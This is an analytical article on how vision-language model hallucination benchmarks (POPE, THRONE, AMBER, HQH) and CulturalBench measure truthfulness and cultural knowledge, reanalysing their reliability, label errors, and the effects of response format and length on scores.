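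In their abstract, Kaul and colleagues call the two kinds of hallucination "often anti-correlated". Their evidence is three pairs of models in which the newer one generally did better on POPE and worse on THRONE, which is weaker than their evidence for the poor correlation. Judging by the models' names, the other two pairs are Adapter-v2 and v2.1, whose F0.5 fell from 68.7% to 68.1%, and MiniGPT-4 and MiniGPT-v2, whose F0.5 fell from 75.5% to 75.2%.

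The declines also disappear on Objects365, a collection with more object classes that none of the 11 models used in training. There, the two Adapter models tie, and the newer MiniGPT and LLaVA models do better than their predecessors. The overall correlation is also positive, at 0.2, but with only 11 models that is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7. The results support the more modest conclusion that progress on POPE did not reliably bring progress in descriptions.

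One of the paper's training experiments also supports this. Kaul and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 to list present and absent objects before answering. Its precision in descriptions rose from 69.9% to 86.1% and its recall from 56.4% to 77.0%. On POPE, its precision rose but its recall fell, so its F1 only increased from 86.1% to 86.7%.

### Asking about every class

POPE's questions cover only six of the 80 classes for each image. Kaul and colleagues therefore made POPE-C, which has questions about all 80 classes for each of the 5,000 images. On POPE-C, LLaVA-1.3's precision dropped from 58.0% to 7.7%, and its F1 from 73.0% to 14.3%. LLaVA-1.5's precision dropped from 81.9% to 58.7%.

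The researchers conclude that POPE severely underestimates hallucination, but much of the drop follows from the larger number of absent objects. Suppose an image contains four of the 80 classes, and a model says "yes" to every object that is present and to one in ten that are absent. With three questions about present objects and three about absent ones, it will average 3 correct and 0.3 incorrect "yes" answers, a precision of 91%. With all 80 questions and the same tendency to err, it will average 4 correct and 7.6 incorrect ones, a precision of 34%.

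POPE-C is still closer to a description in one respect, because a model describing an image can mention any of the absent objects. POPE-C's correlation with THRONE was 0.4, higher than POPE's but still low, so POPE's small sample of questions does not fully explain the difference between the formats. Sampling also has a large effect on scores for descriptions, since limiting THRONE to POPE's selection of classes raised F0.5 by 11 or 12 points on average.

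### AMBER tests both formats on the same images

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) combined a descriptive test and a yes/no test in *AMBER*, a benchmark of 1,004 images. They chose images they believed developers had not used for training. Annotators labelled all visible objects, including backgrounds such as carpets and floors, and listed absent objects that a model might hallucinate. According to *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (2026), the descriptive part covers 337 types of object, compared with COCO's 80.

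For the descriptive part, the model receives the request "Describe this image." A program extracts the nouns and keeps those on AMBER's list of objects. It calculates four measures for each description and averages them over all the images:

- CHAIR = share of the mentioned objects that are not in the image
- Cover = share of the labelled objects that the description mentions
- Hal = 1 if the description contains an invented object, and 0 otherwise
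- Cog = share of the mentioned objects that are on the list of tempting absent ones

The yes/no questions cover the existence of objects, their attributes (state, number and action) and their relations, which here means only whether two objects touch. All the existence questions are about absent objects, so a model that always answered "no" would get them all right. The yes/no F1 uses "no" as the positive class, so recall is the share of false suggestions that the model rejects.

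The table gives six of the nine models that Wang and colleagues tested, in percent.

| Model | CHAIR (lower is better) | Hal (lower is better) | Cover | Yes/no F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 4.6 | 30.7 | 67.1 | 87.4 |
| Qwen-VL | 5.5 | 23.6 | 49.4 | 84.9 |
| CogVLM | 5.6 | 23.6 | 57.2 | 72.3 |
| InstructBLIP | 8.8 | 38.2 | 52.2 | 81.7 |
| LLaVA | 11.5 | 48.8 | 51.0 | 32.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 21.6 | 76.1 | 50.1 | 18.9 |

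CogVLM's descriptions included fewer nonexistent objects than InstructBLIP's, but it did worse on the yes/no questions. When asked about absent objects, LLaVA rejected only 4.4% of them, although 88.5% of the objects in its descriptions were in the image.

Overall, though, the two formats agree much better in AMBER than in THRONE. The rankings of all nine models by CHAIR and by yes/no F1 have a correlation of 0.83. One reason may be that AMBER's models range from the very weak mPLUG-Owl to GPT-4V, while THRONE compared models of similar size. A yes/no test can separate a poor model from an excellent one but still fail to show which of two similar models writes more truthful descriptions.

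### Newer models write more and still invent objects

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SARGO*, ran AMBER's descriptive test on recent open models. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B mentioned 74.7% of the labelled objects, up from 49.4% for Qwen-VL in 2023. But 7.8% of the objects it mentioned were invented, up from 5.5%, and 60.5% of its descriptions contained at least one invented object, up from 23.6%. Some of the change may come from differences in how the two teams ran the test.

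Length can explain much of the rise in the last figure. If each object a model mentions has an independent 5.5% chance of being invented, about 25% of descriptions that name five objects will contain at least one invented object. With a 7.8% chance and twelve objects, the share rises to 62%. *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest* (2026) found that invented objects became more common in longer descriptions and more crowded scenes with every method tested.

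*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent comparison of closed and open questions. Its benchmark, UniHall, has 900 yes/no questions and 1,270 open-ended ones. The table shows four models' hallucination rates, in percent.

| Model | Yes/no questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22.0 | 28.8 |
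| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.0 | 38.1 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B | 21.3 | 62.1 |

Of the four models, GPT-5 hallucinated most often on yes/no questions and least often on open-ended ones. A buyer who saw only the yes/no results would have no reason to prefer it to the much older LLaVA, which hallucinated more than twice as often on open-ended questions.

UniHall does not isolate the effect of the format, because the two sets contain different questions. It covers false factual claims and failures to refuse a question as well as invented objects. An open-ended question about a picture also directs the model to something specific, unlike a request for a description.

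The divergence that Kaul and colleagues found therefore persists in models released after 2024, though UniHall cannot show how large it is for descriptions. In the *DreamRealm* experiments with Qwen3.5-9B, training on ordinary images lowered HallusionBench accuracy but made descriptions more truthful, which suggests that the divergence also affects models from 2026.

### Truthfulness and coverage

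A model can reduce its inventions by leaving things out. One of the rewards in *SARGO*'s training method discourages very short and repetitive answers. When the researchers removed it, the model began to write extremely short answers, and its scores changed as follows, in percent:

| Measure | Full method | Without the reward |
|---|---|---|
| AMBER, CHAIR | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| AMBER, descriptions with an invention | 36.7 | 6.8 |
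| AMBER, Cover | 76.2 | 58.0 |
| THRONE, F0.5 with unanimous votes | 88.0 | 87.8 |

Judged by CHAIR alone, the model had improved greatly. The loss was visible in AMBER's Cover, but THRONE's F0.5 barely changed, even though it includes recall. This may be because F0.5 gives more weight to precision than to recall, or because the short answers still named the main everyday objects on COCO's list. On a separate CHAIR test in the same paper, recall fell only from 75.9% to 72.7%.

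A model can hallucinate less without mentioning fewer of the objects in an image. The full method lowered the model's CHAIR score from 8.0% to 3.9% while raising its Cover from 74.2% to 76.2%. Testers need to report both measures because neither alone shows whether a model has become more accurate or merely more cautious.

How to weigh coverage against correctness depends on the reader. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study of visually impaired people in which some preferred captions that covered more and others preferred captions that were more often correct. THRONE's F0.5 score gives more weight to correctness.

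### What a list of objects leaves out

CHAIR, POPE and THRONE all check whether objects from a fixed list are present. A description that calls a wedding a funeral scores the same on all three as a correct one, provided it mentions the same objects. The same is true of a description that gets the colour of the bride's dress wrong or says that standing guests are sitting. AMBER checks attributes and some relations, but only in its yes/no part.

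A longer list of objects still misses false attributes and relations. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) describes OpenCHAIR, which needs no fixed vocabulary but also checks captions only for invented objects. GIFT, a benchmark introduced in *PLANE* (2026), covers all three kinds of error, with 2,120 labelled objects, attributes and relations in 206 images. A program splits each description into claims of these kinds, and a language-model judge decides which are false. GIFT then reports the share of false claims and a measure of coverage.

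*HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2025) uses human labels to test how well models detect hallucinations in captions. Its 2026 version found that detectors give higher scores to sentences near the beginning of a caption, whether or not they are correct. A model with this bias, used as a judge, could miss a hallucination in an opening sentence.

In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) used human annotators instead. Three people marked the exact words that were wrong in each of 20,000 answers in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Models wrote 18,400 of these answers, and humans created the other 1,600 with deliberate mistakes. The annotators sorted the errors into inventions, wrong descriptions of real things, misread text, miscounts and other errors. They agreed least on randomly chosen model answers, which are closest to what a user would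 see.

Even this scheme has trouble with names and meanings. Annotators had to mark as a hallucination any factual claim they could not verify from the image. If a model recognised the khanjar from the first section and correctly added that men in Oman wear such daggers at weddings, annotators would have to mark the addition as a hallucination.

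## An audit of the reliability and validity of hallucination benchmarks

A model can do well on POPE's yes/no questions and badly on a count of invented objects in its descriptions, so which model looks truthful depends partly on the benchmark. In *Evaluating the Quality of Hallucination Benchmarks for Large Vision-Language Models*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined the benchmarks themselves, using methods that psychologists apply to questionnaires and intelligence tests. They later revised the paper and renamed it *Measuring the Measurers*.

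The audit tested 20 versions of nine open models on six benchmarks: POPE, the two parts of AMBER, the caption test OpenCHAIR, MMHal and GAVIE. In MMHal and GAVIE, the model answers questions in its own words and a language-model judge rates the replies. MMHal covers eight types of error and uses a scale from 0 to 6. GAVIE rates accuracy and relevance separately, each out of 10.

### Four measures of a benchmark's quality

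Three of the four measures are correlations between two sets of scores, S and S′, for the same models. Pearson's correlation is r(S, S′) = Cov(S, S′) ÷ (σ_S × σ_S′), where Cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation. It is 1 when the paired scores, plotted against each other, fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relation.

- test-retest reliability = r(scores, scores from a second run with a different random seed)
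- parallel-forms reliability = r(scores, scores on a reworded version)
- content validity = number of sound items ÷ number of items inspected
- criterion validity = r(benchmark scores, scores from human grading)

An item is sound if its question and reference answer are accurate, clear and unambiguous. For the human grading, an expert read the models' replies to 100 random items from each benchmark and decided whether each reply contained a hallucination.

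The table gives the three correlations from the paper's first version.

| Test | Repetition | Rewording | Human grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| AMBER, yes/no | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| AMBER, descriptions | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| OpenCHAIR | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| MMHal | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| GAVIE | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.31 |

POPE's scores barely change on a second run (0.9996 before rounding), but they poorly predict its scores on reworded questions. Scores on MMHal and GAVIE are more consistent when the questions are reworded, but they agree less with human judgments.

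The revised paper gives MMHal and GAVIE scores of 0.88 to 0.91 for consistency under rewording and 0.75 to 0.79 for agreement with human grading. The change of judge probably explains most of the improvement. Yan and colleagues first used GPT-3.5 to save money, then replaced it with the stronger GPT-4o. The earlier figures of 0.43 and 0.31 therefore reflect a weak judge more than a flaw in open-ended questions.

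### How Qwen-VL-7B answered negated questions

The researchers reworded POPE by negating each question, which reverses the correct answer. For example, "Is there a backpack in the image?" might become "Is there no backpack in the image?" Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 50.0%.

The model answered "yes" to 32.5% of the original questions. Since "yes" is the correct answer to half of them, it must have said "yes" for about 62% of the objects that were present and 3% of those that were absent. From these rates, we can calculate what the model would have scored on the negated questions if it had always understood the negation or always ignored it.

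| Behaviour on negated questions | Accuracy | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always understands the negation | 79.1% | 67.5% |
| Always ignores the negation | 20.9% | 32.5% |
| Qwen-VL-7B's actual answers | 50.0% | 2.1% |

Qwen-VL-7B did neither. It said "no" to almost everything, so its 50% reveals nothing about what it saw in the pictures.

Of the 19 model versions with POPE results, 13 scored above 75% on the original questions. Five of these stayed above 75% when the questions were negated, while the other eight fell to between 37% and 57%. The difference seems to come from the language model inside the system. Two versions of InstructBLIP recognised objects about equally well, but negation lowered the score from 83.1% to 36.8% for the version built on Vicuna-7B, and only from 82.1% to 81.2% for the one built on Flan-T5-XL.

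The low correlation therefore mostly reflects the difference between models that understand negation and models that don't. It is also imprecise, because with 19 models, a measured correlation of 0.36 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.7.

### Negation is a harder change than paraphrase

Models handle negation poorly even when hallucination is not the issue. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) negated 7,379 questions about images, turning "Who wrote this book?" into "Who did not write this book?", and offered two answers to each. Accuracy fell by an average of 29.7 percentage points across 20 models, and from 92.2% to 72.7% for the best model. The paper suggests that training data contains too little negation. Only 1.1% of the conversations used to train LLaVA contain the word "not".

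The problem persists in recent models. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) negated questions that a model had answered correctly. On two sets of questions about images, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 39% and 43% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 26% and 31%.

Yan and colleagues negated the yes/no questions but only paraphrased those in MMHal and GAVIE, so the comparison between formats is unfair. Paraphrasing POPE's questions might have changed its scores very little, and negating MMHal's might have made it as unreliable as POPE. The experiment does show that a yes/no score can depend heavily on a model's tendency to favour one answer, but it doesn't show that open-ended questions are more reliable under the same change.

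### Longer descriptions contain more errors

The two caption tests have a different weakness. When Yan and colleagues replaced "Describe the image." with the equivalent "Provide a description of the image.", some models wrote descriptions of a completely different length. The table shows the effect on AMBER, with the figure for the first prompt before the arrow.

| Model | Average words | Invented objects (CHAIR) |
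|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-Flan-T5-XXL | 105 → 10 | 15.1% → 3.7% |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 81 → 11 | 8.5% → 3.1% |
| Otter | 47 → 63 | 10.2% → 12.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74 → 72 | 6.7% → 7.1% |

On OpenCHAIR, the same change of prompt moved InstructBLIP-Flan-T5-XXL from 15th place to second among 18 model versions.

CHAIR measures the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated, so length alone would not raise it if every mention were equally likely to be wrong. But models tend to start with what is obvious, and *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) found that hallucinations become more frequent towards the end of a response, after dividing each object's position by the response's length. Its experiments with altered images and texts suggest that the accumulated context, rather than length itself, may be the underlying cause.

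In AMBER's ranking, the four model versions with the fewest invented objects also wrote short descriptions. Qwen-VL and three versions of BLIP2 wrote about ten words per image, while LLaVA-1.5-13B, which came fifth, wrote 74. Averaging over several prompts does not solve the problem, according to *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination*, because two sets of prompts can still produce descriptions of very different lengths. A fairer comparison would use descriptions of similar length.

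### What agreement with human grading covers

POPE's correlation of 0.96 with human grading comes from an expert's grades of replies to POPE's own questions. It shows that looking for "yes" or "no" in a reply scores models much as a human reader would, but not that POPE predicts how truthfully a model describes a picture.

The expert also found errors that the automatic scoring missed. One model, when asked whether there was a backpack in an image, answered yes and added that it was on the ground next to a truck. A woman was wearing the backpack and there was no truck nearby, but POPE counts the reply as correct. In GAVIE, a model described a hoodie with an NYPD logo as a jacket with an "NYPT" logo, and the judge gave the description full marks. If such errors are about equally common in every model, the correlation stays high despite them.

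The human grading may have been hasty. One expert spent about three hours on each benchmark. If that expert read 100 replies from each of 20 model versions in that time, each reply would have received about five seconds, which is not enough to check an 80-word description against a picture.

Psychologists also test convergent validity, which is whether tests of the same trait agree with each other. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this test to 56 AI benchmarks. Yan and colleagues did not test it, but their published scores allow a rough check. Across the 17 model versions with both results, the correlation between accuracy on POPE and the share of real objects in AMBER descriptions is only 0.23, close to the rank correlation of 0.2 that Kaul and colleagues found between POPE and THRONE. Excluding the four versions that wrote ten-word descriptions raises the correlation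 from 0.23 to 0.56. Differences in description length may therefore explain much of the disagreement between the two formats, though the number of models is small.

### HQH checks the main answer and then the extra claims

Yan and colleagues also built their own benchmark, HQH (High-Quality Hallucination Benchmark). The revised version has 4,000 open-ended questions, 500 on each of eight subjects: existence, number, attributes such as colour, actions, spatial relations, comparisons, surroundings and text. A language model drafted the questions and reference answers from annotations in Visual Genome, a public image collection, and the researchers removed faulty ones by hand.

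They considered ratings on a scale too difficult for language-model judges, so they gave GPT-4o two simpler tasks. It receives the question, the reference answer and written details of the image, but not the image itself. It first decides whether the main answer matches the reference, and then counts any additional claims that contradict the image. This gives three results:

- main hallucination rate = replies with a wrong main answer ÷ all replies
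- extra hallucinations = number of false additional claims ÷ all replies
- overall hallucination rate = replies with a wrong main answer or at least one false additional claim ÷ all replies

An example from the first version, which asked for a single verdict, shows why the separation helps. Asked what three horses were doing, a model replied that they were standing in a field, with some buildings in the distance. The reference answer was "walking". The judge objected only to the buildings, which were missing from its notes. Checking the main answer first should catch the error about the horses, but a judge without the image still cannot know whether the buildings are there.

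The table gives seven of the 30 results.

| Model | Main answer wrong | Extra false claims per reply | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 0.22 | 37.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 35.5% | 0.12 | 38.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 32.0% | 0.25 | 40.0% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 40.1% | 0.04 | 40.3% |
| GLM-4V-9B | 32.1% | 0.44 | 42.2% |
| MiniCPM-Llama2-v2.5 | 38.0% | 0.35 | 52.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.1% | 0.27 | 57.4% |

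Qwen2-VL-7B gave far more correct main answers than its predecessor, Qwen-VL-7B, but it added so many false details that their overall rates were almost equal. Of MiniCPM's replies with a correct main answer, 23% still contained a false claim.

In the first version, HQH scored 0.995 or more on both kinds of reliability and 0.94 on agreement with human grading. These figures deserve some caution because the researchers calculated both kinds of reliability for each candidate question and kept the questions that did well, which partly explains the high reliability scores. They also devised the measures, and most of the models behind the correlations date from about 2023. Newer models follow instructions more closely and differ less in ability, which could change every figure in the comparison.

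### Later audits of labels and scoring

Yan and colleagues found that more than 10% of the items in POPE and in the yes/no part of AMBER were unsound. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) supports this finding for POPE, after two people relabelled all 500 images. Of the questions labelled "yes", 9.3% had the wrong label and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of those labelled "no". For example, COCO's annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, and parsley on a plate as broccoli.

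These errors favour models that readily answer "yes", because a model that mistakes parsley for broccoli is marked correct. Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous questions moved InternVL2.5-26B from 1st to 10th of 17 models on average F1, and InternVL2.5-78B, which answered "yes" less often, from 12th to 2nd.

Label errors matter more as models improve, because they make up a growing share of the apparent mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026), a paper on making visual models faster, examined 234 answers that POPE's original labels marked as wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 were right, 41 were removed as ambiguous, and 56 were real errors. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) estimates that nearly one POPE question in ten has a wrong or ambiguous label. That is lower than the roughly 15% implied by Neuhaus and Hein's figures, but larger than the gap in scores between many competing models.

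Even a "yes" or "no" can be read from a model in several ways. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) distinguishes four, and could not verify which one produced any of the published results it surveyed.

In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) use saved test results to look for faulty questions. In MMStar, a multiple-choice benchmark, all the readable answers to 134 of the 1,500 questions agreed on an option that the key marks as wrong. A person still needs to check these questions, because models often make the same mistakes. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64 to 74% of the time. In a yes/no test, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer, so their agreement is much weaker evidence of a faulty key. The researchers also measured how much the image improved accuracy on HallusionBench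 questions, to separate those that need the image from those answerable from memory, but this method did no better than chance.

Some newer benchmarks include their own audit. *PVFH-Bench* (2026), which tests for hallucinations induced by a premise in the question, reports that a human check of 200 items confirmed 95.3% of the labels for objects that were present and 99.1% of those for absent objects. A person who graded the replies without seeing the language-model judge's verdicts agreed with it 95.5% of the time. This figure shows how often the judge and a person disagree about individual replies, which a correlation between model averages does not show.

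## CulturalBench and its one set of questions in two formats

CulturalBench tests what language models know about everyday life in 45 countries and regions. It contains no images, so it cannot show whether a model recognises a dish or a garment in a photograph. It is relevant here because Chiu and colleagues ask the same questions in two closed-ended formats. Any gap in scores between the formats therefore has to come from the format or the scoring, unlike the gap between UniHall's two sets of questions.

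### How people wrote and checked the questions

Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *CulturalTeaming*, first tried the method on a small scale. They recruited 45 people from a university for one-hour workshops and gave them a language model to defeat:

1. The writer thinks of a situation from their own life, such as a dinner with colleagues, and turns it into a question with four options. For some writers, a language model drafts the question from a one-sentence description.
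2. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, answers the question, and the writer sees which option it chose and how confident it was.
3. The writer revises the question to make the model fail. The system suggests strategies such as negating the question or using a synonym, and some writers also get hints from GPT-4 about their own question.
4. The writer records the correct answer and explains it.

One question is about etiquette at a company dinner in Korea. GPT-4 chose the correct option, which is to look away from your elders while drinking. A tempting wrong option is to hold your glass with both hands when a younger person pours, but that custom applies when the person pouring is older.

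The workshops produced 252 questions about 34 cultures, almost a third of them about Chinese culture. Scores ranged from 37.7% for Mistral 7B to 72.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. Revision made the questions harder even for models the writers were not trying to defeat. On questions written without AI drafts or hints, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 48.9% to 37.5% by the tenth revision, and GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 60.9% to 50.0%. The extra AI help made less difference. Nine models averaged 51.4% on questions written with it and 54.3% on the others, although GPT-4 Turbo did slightly better on those written with it.

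Five people from the relevant region checked each CulturalBench question, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed on the answer. The first release, in October 2024, had 1,227 questions. The version published in 2025 has 1,696, on 17 topics ranging from food to greetings.

This check removes many mistakes, but a question can still be hard because of awkward wording rather than cultural content. One question in the first release reads, "What is not an uncommon aspect in Nigeria?" Literally, this means "What is common in Nigeria?", yet the only correct answer in the key is the celebration of Thanksgiving, and an emphasis on community and collective responsibility counts as wrong. The writer and the people who checked the question probably lost track of the double negative. Models handle negation poorly in general, as the audit of POPE showed, so a wrong answer to a negated question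 may reveal little about what a model knows of Nigeria.

### The Easy and Hard versions

One question is about the Singaporean custom of reserving a table at a busy food court by leaving a packet of tissues on it. In CulturalBench-Easy, the model picks one of four options, so random guessing scores 25%.

CulturalBench-Hard presents the question four times, each time with one option, and the model labels that option true or false. To get credit, it must label the packet of tissues true and the other three options false. Random answers earn credit 6.25% of the time, by the joint-scoring formula from the first section.

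OpenAI's o1 scored 89.6% on Easy and 61.4% on Hard. All the models that Chiu and colleagues tested scored between 28.7% and 61.5% on Hard. In the first release, GPT-4o showed almost the same drop as o1, scoring 61.5% on Hard, 27.3 points below its score on Easy.

The models did worst on questions about North Africa, South America and the Middle East. GPT-4o beat models from local companies on questions about their own regions, including Mistral on European culture and DeepSeek on Chinese culture. Scores for single countries are much less certain, because the benchmark averages only 38 questions per country. A score of 50% on 38 questions has a margin of error of about plus or minus 16 points.

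### Where the human score comes from

The paper gives human accuracy as 92.4% on both versions, which would put people 3 points ahead of o1 on Easy and 31 points ahead on Hard. But people would be unlikely to score exactly the same on two such different tests, so the shared figure suggests that they answered the questions only once.

Their answers probably came from the checking stage. If at least four of the five checkers agreed with the answer key on every surviving question, their average agreement must be between 80% and 100%. It would be 92.4% if all five agreed on 62% of the questions and four agreed on the rest.

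If the figure does come from this stage, it is a poor baseline for the Hard version, because people would not have had to make all four true/false judgements correctly to get a question right. Someone who got each judgement right 92.4% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right only 73% of the time. The selection of questions also favours people over models, because the writers revised their questions to make a model fail and the researchers then dropped those on which people disagreed. A fair comparison would need new participants to judge the options one at a time.

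### How much of the drop comes from guessing

Chiu and colleagues interpret the drop from Easy to Hard as a sign that models can guess correct answers to multiple-choice questions. To support this, they use a program that picks an option without using the question. It converts the country's name and each option into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for related texts, and picks the option whose embedding is closest to that of the country's name. The program scores 40.4%, well above the 25% expected by chance.

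Some of the questions show why such shortcuts work. One asks on what day Iranian families gather to celebrate Nowruz, the Persian new year. The options are 1 January, 4 July, 1 April and "Nowruz, on the vernal equinox". Only the last has any connection with Iran, and it repeats the name of the festival. A language model could choose it by that association alone, so a correct choice does not prove that the model knows when Nowruz falls.

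The shortcut shows that guessing can earn marks on Easy, but not that guessing explains a drop of 28 points. Suppose a model either knows an answer or picks at random. To score 89.6% on Easy, it would have to know 86% of the answers. It would then score about 87% on Hard, a drop of less than three points. If it used the shortcut instead of picking at random, it would need to know only 83% of the answers, and it would score about 84% on Hard.

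Joint scoring can produce a much larger drop. If a model gets each of the four judgements right 88.5% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right 61% of the time. o1 scored close to 88.5% on Easy and almost exactly 61% on Hard.

The closeness of those two percentages could be a coincidence, since picking one option and judging a single option are different tasks. A simple model from the study of perception connects them. Suppose the model gives every option a plausibility rating. The ratings of right and wrong options each follow a bell curve, and the average right option is 2.42 standard deviations above the average wrong one. On Easy, the model picks the option with the highest rating, which is the right one 89.6% of the time. On Hard, it has no other options to compare, so it accepts any option whose rating is above a cutoff. If the cutoff is c standard deviations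 above the average wrong option, then:

score on Hard = Φ(2.42 − c) × Φ(c)³

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean. The first factor is the chance of accepting the right option, and the second is the chance of rejecting all three wrong ones. With a cutoff halfway between the two averages, the model gets 88.7% of single judgements right and scores 62% on Hard. The best possible cutoff raises the Hard score to 67%.

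| How the model answers | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Knows 86% of the answers and otherwise picks at random | 89.6% | 87% |
| Knows 83% and otherwise uses the shortcut on Easy, random judgements on Hard | 89.6% | 84% |
| Rates every option, with the best cutoff | 89.6% | 67% |
| Rates every option, with the cutoff halfway | 89.6% | 62% |
| o1, as measured | 89.6% | 61.4% |

A model with the same knowledge in both formats can therefore lose as many points as o1 did. The pattern fits partial knowledge much better than blind guessing. A model with partial knowledge often rates the right option as more plausible than the others, but not by enough to judge every option correctly when each is shown separately.

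The calculation assumes that all questions are equally difficult and that a model's errors on a question's four options are independent. In practice, questions vary in difficulty, and a model that is always right about some customs and usually wrong about others would lose fewer points than calculated. Joint scoring may therefore explain somewhat less of the drop than the table suggests.

Another likely cause is that showing one option at a time changes some of the questions. One question asks for the preferred way of cooking eggs in Spain. The right answer is omelette, and the other options are scrambled, poached and over-easy eggs. Someone who sees all four only has to decide that omelettes are more popular than the rest, but someone who sees only "scrambled" has to judge whether scrambled eggs are the favourite without knowing what alternative the question writer had in mind.

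*CultureForest* (2026), a text benchmark of reasoning about cultural norms, similarly distinguishes choosing from given options ("relative discrimination") from answering with less guidance ("absolute discrimination"). The best models scored above 90% in its easiest mode but much lower in the two harder ones. In the harder modes, scores fell far more for smaller models than for large ones, and the differences between countries grew. The paper concludes that results from the easiest mode may overestimate what models can do.

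Publishing models' accuracy on single CulturalBench judgements would help to separate the explanations. Depending on how its errors are spread over the questions, o1 could have got anywhere from 61.4% to 90.4% of single judgements right. These percentages would need a sensible baseline, because on questions with one right answer, a model that always says "false" gets 75% of single judgements right and scores zero on Hard.

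### Questions with several right answers

Some questions have more than one right answer. In the first release, one question is how people in Lebanon typically welcome each other, and the answer key lists both a firm handshake and three kisses on the cheeks as correct. A model that marks only the kisses as correct gets no credit for the question in the Hard format.

The models' average accuracy was 49.6% on questions with one right answer and 20.9% on those with several. Chiu and colleagues conclude that models tend to settle on a single answer. Their example is "What utensils do the Chinese usually use?" People in China eat with both chopsticks and spoons, though chopsticks are the obvious answer.

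A general tendency to answer "false" would also lower the scores on these questions. A model that randomly answers "true" a quarter of the time gets credit for 10.5% of questions with one right answer and 3.5% of those with two.

But this reluctance alone cannot easily explain the whole gap. If the models accepted right options equally often on both kinds of question and never accepted a wrong one, they would have to accept right options 49.6% of the time to match the first score. With independent judgements, they would then accept both right options in a pair 24.6% of the time (0.496²). If they sometimes accepted wrong options too, they would have to accept right ones more often to reach 49.6%, which would raise the prediction for pairs. The measured 20.9% is below even the lowest prediction. Questions with three right answers could account for the difference, but so could models recognising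 the best-known custom and missing the less famous one.

The two averages don't show which right answers the models missed. If the models usually accept chopsticks and reject spoons, they are relying on a stereotype. If they reject chopsticks about as often as spoons, the format is the more likely cause. The published answer keys and the models' individual judgements would be enough to check this.

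Stereotypes can also enter through the questions. *CulturalBench* asks what "the Chinese" usually use, which assumes that one answer fits more than a billion people. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) criticises this generic phrasing because it can express stereotyped knowledge. The checking stage may add to the problem, since four out of five people are less likely to agree on a custom that divides opinion within their country. In the pilot, one writer included such a difference in the answer to a question about what counts as vegetarian in India. The correct option accepts three definitions, which differ on whether eggs and root vegetables are allowed. GPT-4 chose it, while other models chose one of the narrower definitions.

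### Scores in 2026

Recent results on CulturalBench come mostly from open models, and developers do not always use both versions. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, October 2026), a report on a family of open models from Switzerland, gives results only for the multiple-choice version. Models with about 8 billion parameters scored between 46.7% and 69.4%, and those with about 70 billion scored between 34.4% and 82.6%.

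These scores are not directly comparable with o1's 89.6% because Xu and colleagues counted the option to which each model assigned the highest probability as its choice, instead of having it write an answer. The lowest score among the large models, 34.4%, is below the 40.4% that the embedding shortcut achieves without the question. A model of that size is unlikely to have less cultural knowledge than every small model in the comparison, so its low score may reflect the scoring method more than its knowledge.

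For the Hard version, Wizwand's *Cultural Reasoning on CulturalBench-Hard (CB-H) (test)* (2026) lists results from April. Qwen3-32B scored 44.6%, Llama 3.1 8B 37.4% and Ministral 3 8B 26.7%. The C-Mining method raised Qwen3-32B's score to 47.0% and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's from 34.8% to 40.8%. Wizwand's broader list, *cultural alignment*, gives best scores of 63.5% on Hard and 90.8% on Easy, but two different methods achieved them, so the gap does not measure the effect of the format.

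The best listed scores are only slightly above o1's in the original paper. An aggregator's list depends on which papers it includes, so these scores don't show that progress has stopped. Small open models are also a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. A useful update would test the strongest models on both versions and report their single judgements.

### Customs the model has to bring up itself

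Both versions of CulturalBench include the custom in the prompt. In the tissue question, the packet is one of the options on Easy and part of a statement to judge on Hard. A visitor to Singapore who asks for advice about lunch at a crowded food court gives no such hint. A model that passes both versions might recommend several dishes without mentioning that a packet of tissues on a table means someone has reserved it.

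*CulturALL* (2026) comes closer to this situation. It has 2,610 tasks in 14 languages, covering 51 regions. In one task, the model has to work out for itself which festival is relevant and what customs apply to flowers. The researchers tested 15 model set-ups and removed every task that all of them solved. Of the remaining tasks, 55% were each solved by no more than four set-ups. Removing the easiest tasks makes the benchmark look harder, so this figure doesn't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

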